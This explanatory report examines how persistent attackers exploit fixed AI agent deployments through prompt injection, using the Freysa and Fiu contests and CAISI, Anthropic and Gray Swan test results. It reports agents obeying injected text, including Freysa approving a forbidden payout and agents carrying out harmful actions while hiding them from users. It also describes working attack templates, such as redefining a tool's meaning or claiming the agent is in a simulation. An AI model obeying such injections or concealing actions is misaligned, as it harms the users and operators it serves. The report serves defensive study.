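# How fixed, long-running deployments of AI agents favour attackers who keep trying

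## What an attacker gains when the target stays the same

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can search an inbox, open web pages, run commands in a terminal or pay someone from a wallet. The model reads its instructions and the task, chooses a tool, gets the result back as text, and repeats this loop of choosing tools and reading results until it has finished. The loop gives outsiders a way in, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). Tool results enter the same stream of text as the operator's instructions, and some of what tools return comes from strangers.

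Prompt injection is text written to make an agent follow an attacker instead of its operator or user. It is direct when the attacker talks to the agent, as any customer of a support bot can. It is indirect when the text is in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a shared file or a web page. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls one type of indirect injection "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces it to an old fault in computer security, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In August 2026, practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the security risks of language-model applications for the third year running, in a list published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Recorded incidents are still relatively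 few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

Jailbreaks are closely related to prompt injection, but in a jailbreak the user is the adversary and wants the model to produce something its developer forbids. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that injection is harder to defend against because a model can refuse a jailbreak, whereas an agent that finds an injected instruction in an email still has to read the rest of the email to do its user's task. Much of the careful research on repeated attempts used jailbreaks, so they come up often below.

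A fixed deployment is an agent whose model, instructions, tools and defences stay the same while attackers interact with it. In *A Research Agenda*, a short paper on defending classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as images into categories), Goodfellow (2019) explained that developers freeze their models so that they can test them rigorously and then rely on them. At the time, nobody could verify in advance that a model that keeps learning after release would keep behaving well. But an attacker can also rely on a frozen model staying the same.

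In a fixed deployment, the same text in the same situation has the same chance of causing the same bad action in June as it had in January. The agent's behaviour is still unpredictable, because the inbox changes, users ask for different things, and the model picks its words partly by chance.

### Resampling, search and replay

Resampling means sending the same attack again. It can work because a model's output varies from one run to the next, so a request refused once may be answered on a later try. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by sending 50 harmful requests, with no added tricks, to Llama 2-7B, a small, older open model, 100 times each. Their stricter automated judge found no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but after 100 tries it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. In what they describe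 as an informal reading of the answers, they put that share at about 42%.

A cruder judge, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put the success rate at 100%. Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that mislabels 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, will report at least one false success for about 40% of requests after 50 tries. This matters less with agents, because the tester can usually check whether the action, such as a money transfer, took place.

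Search means using feedback from earlier attempts to improve the attack. Even a failure can suggest what to try next, depending on whether the agent ignored the email, asked its user for confirmation, or began the transfer and then stopped. *SIR* (2026), a method for testing agents that operate a computer, does this systematically with two loops. One composes an injection for a particular task. The other reviews the agent's actions in runs where the attack failed and distils general principles into a library, which later injections draw on. The feedback can also be much less detailed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that one family of attacks trains an attacking model by trial and error, using only whether each attempt worked.

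An earlier paper by the PIPETTE group gives a rough idea of how much search adds. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of attack against published defences on a small open model: texts written in advance, and procedures that revised the text after seeing each result. The most successful prewritten attack against each defence worked in 21.7% of cases on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful revising attack. The difference probably overstates the benefit of search, because they ran the prewritten attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing, ran the revising attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones.

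Replay means reusing an attack that has worked, whether on the same agent or on other copies of it. The attacker can also share or sell the attack. Because of replay, Goodfellow calls any fixed model, including one with randomness built in, a "sitting duck", and he worked through the simplest case. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of ordinary images wrong, and an attacker may submit 10,000 images. Finding a mistake takes 50 tries on average (one divided by the error rate). The attacker then submits that same image 9,950 more times, and the classifier's overall error rate is about 99.5%. A better classifier only lengthens the search. To keep the overall error rate down to 5% over those 10,000 images, it would need to be wrong only about once in 10,000, and even that would not be enough in a longer deployment.

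Randomness makes replay less dependable, because a replayed attack on an agent works only at its own success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on chance in jailbreaking, separates attacks that work at least once in *k* tries from attacks that work in all *k*. An attack with a 30% chance per attempt works at least once in ten tries 97% of the time, but it works all ten times only about six times in a million. That is good enough for a thief who needs one transfer and can try ten times, but not for someone who wants to sell the attack as a reliable tool.

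Of these gains, resampling needs only randomness, while search and replay need a target that stays the same. If an operator replaces the agent every night with a different one, and each has a 1% chance of falling for a given email, an attacker who sends that email every day for 100 days is as likely to succeed as against a single agent with the same odds. But what the attacker learned from a failure on Monday may no longer be true on Tuesday, and an email that worked on Monday may not work again. How much the swap hinders search and replay depends on transfer, meaning how often an attack found on one model or configuration works on another. If the replacements share the old agent's weaknesses, the swap achieves little. If an agent had no randomness, repeating a failed attack in the same circumstances would never succeed, but a successful attack would work every time its circumstances recurred.

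### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Papers on this subject often call attackers "adaptive", a word with two meanings that PIPETTE (He et al.) distinguishes in a footnote. In the machine-learning literature, an adaptive attacker is often one who knows how the defence works, which the paper calls "defense-adaptive". In the security community, it is one who refines the attack by repeatedly interacting with the target, which the paper calls "iterative-adaptive". Plainer terms are *defence-aware* for the first and *adaptive* for the second.

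An attacker who has read a published description of a filter and writes one email designed to get past it is defence-aware but not adaptive. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter but sends 300 versions of an email, keeping what seems to help, is adaptive but not defence-aware. PIPETTE's threat model assumes an attacker who is both, who knows the agent's architecture, input format and defence and can query the agent repeatedly and watch what it does.

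A defence that survives one attempt by a well-informed attacker in testing may still fail against a badly informed attacker who can try hundreds of times. Both kinds of attacker gain from a fixed deployment. A defence-aware attacker's knowledge stays useful for as long as the operator keeps the same defence, while an adaptive attacker can start with no knowledge and learn from the target itself.

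### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 1%), the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 400. Half of all attackers would have succeeded by their 69th attempt, without improving the attack. A tester who tried the same attack only once would most likely have seen it fail and recorded a pass.

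Putting a benchmark's average success rate into this formula usually gives the wrong result. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, each a different pairing of user task and attacker's goal. The attack has a 30% chance of success per attempt in 20 of them and no chance in the other 80. The average is 6%, from which the formula predicts a 46% success rate after ten attempts. The true figure is 19%, because ten attempts are enough to break nearly all of the 20 vulnerable scenarios but no number of attempts will break the other 80.

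| Attempts per scenario | Formula applied to the 6% average | True share of scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 17% | 13% |
| 10 | 46% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 20% |

Whenever scenarios differ, applying the formula to the average overstates how much of the system will fall after more than one attempt. CAISI's repeated tests, described in the next section, show a gap of this sort in practice. But an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose one of the 20 weak ones, where ten attempts succeed 97% of the time, so the 6% average badly understates the danger in those scenarios.

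Real scenarios are more mixed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests against several well-known models. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, in line with the formula. The average success rate across all requests rose far more slowly, because a minority of requests had only a tiny chance of succeeding on each attempt. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was the exception. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no such minority to slow the average.

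Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a forecasting method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They describe the spread of success rates across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts then falls roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where a small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero. With α at 0.4, a value they use in simulations, making ten times as many attempts still leaves about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken. By contrast, for a single request with a 1% chance of success per attempt, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts the chance that it remains unbroken from 37% to less than 0.01%.

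One method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Which attack works better can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes simple changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Someone who tests each attack only once may therefore misjudge which is more dangerous when attackers can keep trying.

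The exact shape of the curve is disputed. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent keeps drifting upwards as attempts accumulate, so the holdouts would eventually fall faster than a fixed power law predicts. His experiments used models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents, so the question is probably still open for deployed systems. He also separates rerunning the same text from drawing a fresh random variant of it, which other work had lumped together, and finds that some mixture of the two can use less computing than fresh variants alone. Neither method uses feedback from earlier attempts, so even drawing random variants is closer to resampling than to search.

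Search breaks the arithmetic in a different way, because *p* itself changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker learns enough from each failure to add one percentage point. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 43%, compared with 10% if *p* stays at 1%. These numbers are invented, but *SIR* and similar methods exploit the same mechanism. Rewriting an attack can also make it possible to succeed in a scenario where the original had no chance, so the 20% ceiling in the table holds only against an attacker who never learns. Neither the simple formula nor the corrected average captures this. Nguyen and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks need not fit the formula, and Biroli excludes self-revising attacks from his model.

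### When one success is enough

Security people often say that the defender has to stop every attempt, while the attacker needs only one to work. This is true to a point, but it assumes that attempts take few resources, that the attacker learns something from them, and that nobody punishes the failures.

Goodfellow's paper gives two contrasting examples. In the first, a guard at the door of a secure building photographs each visitor for a face-recognition system, and an intruder hopes to fool it with specially patterned glasses. Each failed try may end in arrest, and coming back in different glasses makes arrest more likely. The intruder therefore gets very few attempts, so a low error rate is a deterrent. In the second, a propagandist wants to get a fake image past a detector of synthetic media, so he uploads many candidates from anonymous accounts, sees which ones are flagged, and spreads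 one that gets through. Because failed uploads carry no penalty, a detector that is right 99% of the time may be close to useless.

A public AI support bot that answers anyone for free and shows its full reply is close to the image detector. An AI assistant that reads one person's email is closer to the guarded door, because a hundred strange messages may catch the owner's attention and the sender may learn very little from them. If the injected text asks the agent to forward a file, the sender knows the attack worked when the file arrives. If no file arrives, the sender can't tell whether the agent ignored the text, flagged it or never opened the message.

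Guarding the live system protects much less if the attacker can practise on a copy. Goodfellow points out that intruders could buy their own copy of a commercial face-recognition system, test glasses on it, and turn up once, wearing a pair that works. Many agents are also commercial products that an attacker can obtain. *Conartist* (2026), a study of multi-step injection against agents that operate a computer, assumes an outsider who can legitimately use the same public agents as the victim, such as OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code. The researchers ran their target on their own machine with stand-in websites and email, and adjusted the attack according to what the agent did. Such rehearsal is inexpensive and informative, and the victim never sees it. However, the copy will lack any private instructions or extra filters that a particular operator has added, so an attack developed on it must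 still work despite those differences.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses a simple model to show that punishment can greatly change the outcome. An attacker faces *n* defences and breaks each with probability *p* per attempt. The attacker benefits from a fixed target because a broken defence stays broken for that attacker. If someone discovers the attacker, however, the defender can repair everything. Breaking all the defences takes an average of *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* failed attempts. If each failure goes unnoticed with probability *u*, a single attacker gets through with a probability of about *u* raised to the power *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

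Suppose there are five defences, an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each one per attempt, and each failure has a 5% chance of being detected. The attacker has to go undetected through 45 failures, which happens about 10% of the time, so even weak detection stops most lone attackers. If ten attackers work separately, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If nobody is watching for failures, *u* is 1, and every attacker who keeps trying gets through, however many defences there are.

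## Two public agents: Freysa lost its money, Fiu kept its secrets

Real attackers seldom publish their failures, so it is usually hard to tell how many tries a successful attack took. The organisers of two public contests counted the attempts. In November 2024, players paid to send messages to Freysa, an agent that controlled a prize of about $47,000, and the 482nd message won the money. From February 2026, people sent more than 6,000 emails to Fiu, an email assistant with a file of secrets, and nobody got the file.

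### Freysa

Freysa's developers launched it on 22 November 2024 as "the world's first adversarial agent game". In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Simon Willison described it as effectively a prompt injection contest with a financial incentive. Anyone could pay in ether, a cryptocurrency, to send the agent a message of up to 1,000 characters. The agent had one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. Approving a transfer sent the whole prize to the player and ended the game. The developers instructed the agent never to approve one, and added that this rule "cannot change under any circumstances". They published both the instructions and the source code.

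Only the model's judgement protected Freysa's money. Starlog's *Freysa*, a summary of the project's documentation, describes no human approval and no filter on the agent's output. Once the model approved a transfer, a program on the blockchain paid out automatically. A separate check on payments makes such an agent harder to exploit. In the contest behind *APort Vault* (2026), attackers tried to make a payment agent send money to a recipient its policy didn't allow, but an authorisation layer outside the model also had to approve the payment. Nobody claimed the $5,000 top prize, despite 853 recorded attacks on the level that offered it.

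Freysa's 195 players sent an average of about two and a half messages each. Some tried to talk the agent into breaking its rule. One, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), posed as a security auditor. Another argued that approving the transfer would build trust between humans and AI.

The winner, a player known as p0pular.eth, sent a message that redefined the approval tool as the way to accept incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Under that definition, approving the transfer did not break the rule against paying out, so the agent approved it and the player received the prize. The winner was defence-aware, because the message used the names of both tools, which anyone could find in the public code. The winner may also have been adaptive, but neither Willison nor The Block reports how many messages p0pular.eth had sent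 before.

One success in 482 messages is a rate of about 0.2%, but that figure averages over very different messages. The winning message may have had a much higher chance of working, and nobody could replay it to check because the game was over. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* later reported that a player won the second game, with a prize of $12,920, in a similar way. The general strategy was still useful after everyone, including the developers, had seen it.

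### A fee that rose with every message

The first message to Freysa cost $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%, up to a cap of $4,500. Message *n* therefore cost 10 × 1.0078^(*n* − 1) dollars, or about $420 for the 482nd. Willison gives the final fee as $444.36 and The Block as $449.22. Players paid in ether, whose dollar price changes daily, which probably explains some of the difference. The Decoder reports $418.93 as the average cost per message, but that is almost certainly the price of the last message. An average that high would mean the players spent over $200,000 in total.

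At a flat $10, the 482 messages would have cost the players $4,820 in total. Under the rising fee they cost roughly $53,000, or eleven times as much. However, 70% of every fee went into the prize, which started at $3,000, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*. The reward for winning therefore rose along with the price of trying. Dividing the fee by the prize gives the chance of success a player needed to break even:

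| Message | Fee | Prize at stake | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | $22 | $4,000 | 0.5% |
| 300 | $102 | $11,300 | 0.9% |
| 482 | $420 | $39,800 | 1.1% |

These figures follow from the published rule. The actual prize was larger, at $47,316, perhaps again because of the price of ether.

The fee grew 42-fold, but the chance of winning that an attacker needed to break even only about tripled, and it had almost stopped rising by the end. With continued fee growth, it would level off at about 1.1%, which is the fee's growth rate (0.78%) divided by the prize's share of the fees (70%). The fee was capped at $4,500, which the game would have reached at around message 788. After that, each message would have added $3,150 to the prize while the fee stayed the same, so the chance needed to break even would have fallen with each failed attempt.

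If the developers had kept the fees for themselves and left the prize at $3,000, the 482nd player would have needed a 14% chance of success to break even on the $420 fee. A business that charges for messages is closer to this position, because the fees that attackers pay do not normally add to what they can steal.

The fees put people off. The developers capped them at $20 in the second game because, according to a statement issued in Freysa's name, "many humans were scared to message Freysa due to the great costs". But all players shared one price, so each failed message raised it for everyone. An operator who copied this rule would charge ordinary customers more each time an attacker failed.

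### Fiu

Fernando Irarrázaval built the Fiu challenge over a weekend. He gave the assistant a file called secrets.env and invited anyone to try to make it leak the contents by emailing it. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI agent, and used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Its only special protection was about 15 lines of instructions, which forbade it to reveal the file, or to change its own configuration, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email.

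People posed as administrators, compliance auditors and incident responders, and several wrote in French, Spanish or Italian. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Irarrázaval reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026) that by June Fiu had received more than 6,000 emails from over 2,000 people without leaking anything.

His earlier account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. It covers only the first three days, up to 20 February, and the later count includes those emails. The average number of emails per sender rose from about 2.5 to about 3 between the two counts. As with Freysa, most of the messages came from many people making a few attempts each.

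The attackers paid nothing to keep trying, but their emails cost the defender, Irarrázaval, more than $500 in model use, or about 8 cents each. Google also suspended Fiu's email account for three days. The bounty was small, starting at $100 and reaching $1,000 on 26 February, according to the challenge's website, HackMyClaw (2026).

To save money, Irarrázaval told Fiu not to reply to anyone without his approval. Fiu could still send email, and getting it to do so was part of the challenge. An attacker who wanted the secrets in a reply had to get Fiu to break two rules, the one about the file and the one about replying.

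The no-reply rule also gave attackers very little feedback, since a failed email normally got no answer. But in hentrep's *HackMyClaw* (2026), a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, Irarrázaval said he had once told Fiu to send sarcastic replies to the last 50 attackers. A public log also listed the emails, and on the first day it also showed how Fiu had classified them. A label such as "social engineering" gives an attacker some information, but far less than a full reply. Irarrázaval thought that a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

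### What 6,000 failures can prove

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a success rate *p* could still be after *n* failures in a row. They set the chance of such a run, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives approximately 3/*n*. For 6,000 emails, the limit is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. If the true success rate were higher than that, 6,000 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

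Even if this limit is correct, the success rate could be as high as 0.05%, which would give someone who sent 1,000 emails a 39% chance of getting the secrets at least once. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 6,000 failures are too few to establish that.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts were comparable and independent, and Fiu's were neither. Suppose that 5,900 of the emails were crude attempts that could not have worked on this model, and only 100 were skilful. The limit for skilful attacks would then be about 3%, which is 60 times the limit for all 6,000 emails. The emails did vary in quality. Irarrázaval wrote in February that the obvious ones failed immediately, while fake support tickets and similar approaches "got closer". And if one person's emails tend to be versions of the same idea, it makes more sense to count people. With 2,000 people and no success, the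 limit is 0.15% per person.

Some of the 6,000 emails may hardly count as attempts. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails that looked like more of the same attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. One commenter in hentrep's thread suspected that Gmail's spam filter was blocking many others before they reached Fiu.

Freysa shows that a long run of failed attacks can be weak evidence about the next one. After 481 failed messages, the rule of three put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.6% per message. Message 482 then worked. That could have been luck, but the winning message was probably a different kind of attack, and the failed appeals to Freysa's conscience had given almost no evidence about it. Willison (2026), linking to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, took a similar view of Fiu. He thought AI companies' training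 against injection was making attacks much harder, but he advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

### How far each agent remembered earlier attacks

Neither agent was a perfectly fixed target, because earlier attacks could affect how each one handled the next. Freysa's model read previous players' messages as well as the new one. SourcePulse says it drew on all past interactions, whereas Starlog mentions a window of more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that covered at least ten earlier messages. A 1,000-character message is roughly 250 tokens, so 50,000 tokens would hold about 200 full-length messages, or fewer if the replies were included. By the end, the model may therefore no longer have been reading the oldest attempts.

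This shared history could have helped either side, since a string of obvious tricks might make the model more likely to refuse but also gives an attacker more text to exploit. The winner wrote that a new session had begun, which may have weakened the influence of the earlier messages. A commenter in hentrep's thread, mpeg, reported winning another large contest by getting the model to treat the preceding text as part of a different context.

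With Fiu, the history seems to have mostly helped the defender. At around the 500th email, the agent wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". At first it read emails in batches, and blatant attacks at the start of a batch made it more suspicious of the rest. Another commenter, tylervigen, noticed within hours that Fiu was filing messages as suspicious that it would earlier have filed as friendly greetings.

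Irarrázaval agreed that batching affected the test and later changed the setup so that Fiu read each email in a fresh context. He does not say how many of the 6,000 emails came before the change, or whether he deleted the note in Fiu's memory, which a fresh context would not necessarily remove.

A real attacker would probably meet a less suspicious agent, because a single carefully written email would arrive among a day's invoices and newsletters rather than hundreds of cruder attempts. The suspicion is also a drawback, since an assistant that files friendly greetings as attacks is not much use to its owner.

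### Why the outcomes differed

The two contests differed in almost every respect that matters to a persistent attacker.

| | Freysa | Fiu |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An unspecified, publicly available model of 2024 | Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026 |
| Instructions | Public from the start | Outlined at first, with a link to the configuration by 20 February |
| Price per attempt | $10, rising to over $400 | Free |
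| Feedback | A reply to each message | Normally none |
| Reward | About $47,000 | $100, later $1,000 |
| What a winning attack had to do | Trigger one tool | Reveal a file and get it out |

With so many differences and only two cases, no one can say how much each difference contributed. The price cannot explain why Fiu held out, since its attackers could try for free. Fiu's newer model probably made a large difference. Irarrázaval saw in its written reasoning that it kept referring back to his short instructions. In hentrep's thread, a user who ran OpenClaw on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, said that it got confused about who it was talking to and gave away secrets when no one was attacking it.

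If another comment in the thread is right, the model cannot fully explain Fiu's result. A user called veganmosfet claimed to have injected OpenClaw through an automated Gmail connection while it was running the same model, Opus 4.6. According to the comment, the weakness was that OpenClaw passed the text of emails to the model as if the user had written it. The comment gives no details that would allow a check, but Fiu's result comes from one particular setup and may not hold for others.

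Published instructions helped Freysa's winner by supplying the names of the tools. Fiu's attackers could have gained even more after Irarrázaval posted a link to its configuration, because anyone could then have built a similar assistant and practised on it with full feedback, as the *Conartist* researchers did with their own copies of commercial agents. But most of the emails had already arrived by then, and the $1,000 prize would not have paid for much practice.

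Irarrázaval has said that, with unlimited credits, he would have Fiu answer every email so that attackers could probe its limits. He would also run the same challenge on weaker models to find out where the defence starts to fail.

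## How success grows with the number of attempts: NIST, Anthropic and Gray Swan tests

The people who attacked Freysa and Fiu averaged two or three messages each. In a controlled test, testers can set the number of attempts in advance and attack the same scenario 10, 25 or 200 times. They report two success rates. The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that work. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts works.

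### Twenty-five tries at the same scenario

CAISI, which is part of NIST, published an early measurement in January 2025. It tested agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October 2024. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings from ETH Zurich in which an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data containing an injection. The mildest of the attacker's five goals was to have the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to have it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

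On a single try, the attacks achieved these goals 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. About one in five scenarios therefore withstood all 25 attempts, whereas fewer than one in a billion would have if the chance of success had been 57% per attempt in every scenario. Both averages would result if the attacks had a 71% chance per attempt in four-fifths of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The real rates were surely more varied, since CAISI found that some goals were much easier to achieve than others. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was one of the easier goals and one of the most dangerous.

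Writing new attacks for this particular model raised the success rate more than repeating attacks did. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest older attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. That is about a sevenfold increase, compared with 1.4-fold for repetition, though repetition started from 57%, which left less room for improvement. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack settings, although they were developed only on office tasks.

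The model is two years old, and later Claude models resist injection far better, so these results are mainly useful as an early example of two effects that also appear in newer tests.

### Anthropic's counts, from one attempt to 200

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing what the model can do and how it behaves in safety tests. Several recent cards give attack success rates by number of attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 came from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten, fairly close to the measured rate, and 99% after 100, far above it.

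In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, attackers' success depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent operating a graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Under the formula, it would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without the safeguards. The two percentages for 200 attempts match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic uses for computer-use tests in its later cards. If the earlier test was the same size, one more successful scenario would have raised the result by seven percentage points.

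The later cards use two main kinds of test. One replays stored attacks that people wrote during Gray Swan's competitions and that worked on several models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for 1,130 of these attacks in 28 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. In September, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with a larger set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The success rates were 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

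The other kind uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test's own scenarios. For coding, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the new ones. Shade makes 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and risk detection each time they try. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent avoids some of that risk.

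The table compares the per-scenario results with the formula. All the figures are for models without safeguards designed specifically against injection.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AgentDojo | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
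| Opus 4.8, coding (July) | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Opus 5, coding (July) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
| Opus 5, graphical interface (July) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5, stored attacks (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Fable 5.1, stored attacks (September) | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

### Why the formula predicts too much

The clearest case is Opus 5 in a graphical interface, where Shade made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. Each attempt in that scenario had roughly a 7.5% chance of succeeding, so at least one success in 200 attempts was almost certain. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the same number of successes would have been spread across about nine of them.

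The formula fits only the Fable 5.1 row. The 0.07% in the table comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. When success is this rare, 15 attempts succeed almost 15 times as often as one, even if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. The close match is therefore not evidence that the scenarios were equally hard.

A scenario that withstands 200 attempts may still be breakable, because all 200 came from one attacker and may have shared the same weakness. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. In Anthropic's September tests, the older version broke 27 of the 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, with 2.68% of its attempts succeeding. The stronger version broke all 40, including the 13 that the older version had failed to break, and 90.93% of its attempts succeeded.

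The same comparison shows that a partial safeguard can do little to stop an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic's injection probes inspect what tools return and flag suspicious text before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but that attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the probes would have raised the average number of attempts needed to break one from about one to between five and six. The probes helped more against the older attacker, cutting the number of broken scenarios from 27 to 11.

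In browser tests, Anthropic combined the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, compared with 29 successes when both safeguards were off. By the rule of three, 1,100 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.27% per attempt. Anthropic reused the attacks from earlier testing on Claude Opus 4.7, so the test didn't measure how well the two safeguards resist an attacker who learns to get past them.

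### What 464 attackers found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, or 585 each on average. In most scenarios the agent used office or shopping tools or worked on code, and in eight it operated a graphical interface.

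The participants had much better information than Fiu's attackers. They could see the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. They wrote text for one place that an outsider might control, such as a product review or a code comment, and then saw how the agent responded. They could revise as often as they liked before asking for a verdict. But each attack had only one turn, so they couldn't hold a long exchange with the agent.

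An attack normally counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and the agent's final reply to its user showed no sign of it. Concealment helps a persistent attacker because an unnoticed attack can be used again. Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those. The 16% figure matters more for a thief who needs one transfer and doesn't care if it is discovered afterwards.

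Despite Opus 4.5's low attack success rate, participants succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly across equally hard scenarios, a 0.5% success rate would have produced at least one success in about 30 of them. Participants chose their own targets, so this comparison is rougher than those in the table, but the successes were again concentrated in fewer scenarios.

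For every model, the total number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. The crowd did not run out of working attacks, though many of the later ones were probably variations on earlier ones, since the researchers removed only exact duplicates. Participants probably learned as they went. Their success rate could have stayed steady anyway, because people who had broken the easy scenarios could move on to harder ones, and the second main wave brought new scenarios. For several models, successes rose sharply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found an effective strategy at that point and begun reusing it.

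The most widely applicable attack template told the agent that it was in a simulation and that the injected text was the simulation's control panel. The researchers found 63 nearly identical successful attacks that used this template, all written by one person. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next three most widely applicable templates also came from one person each, while nine people contributed to the fifth.

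This suggests that a crowd gives an attacker a better chance of including someone with unusual skill, as well as more attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 can invent a template that works in many scenarios. A lone attacker has a 1% chance of being such a person, but a crowd of 464 has a 99% chance of including at least one. An ordinary participant might never think of the template, even with 464 times as many attempts. Once it exists, anyone who obtains it can use it, whatever their skill. In the competition, too, a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results.

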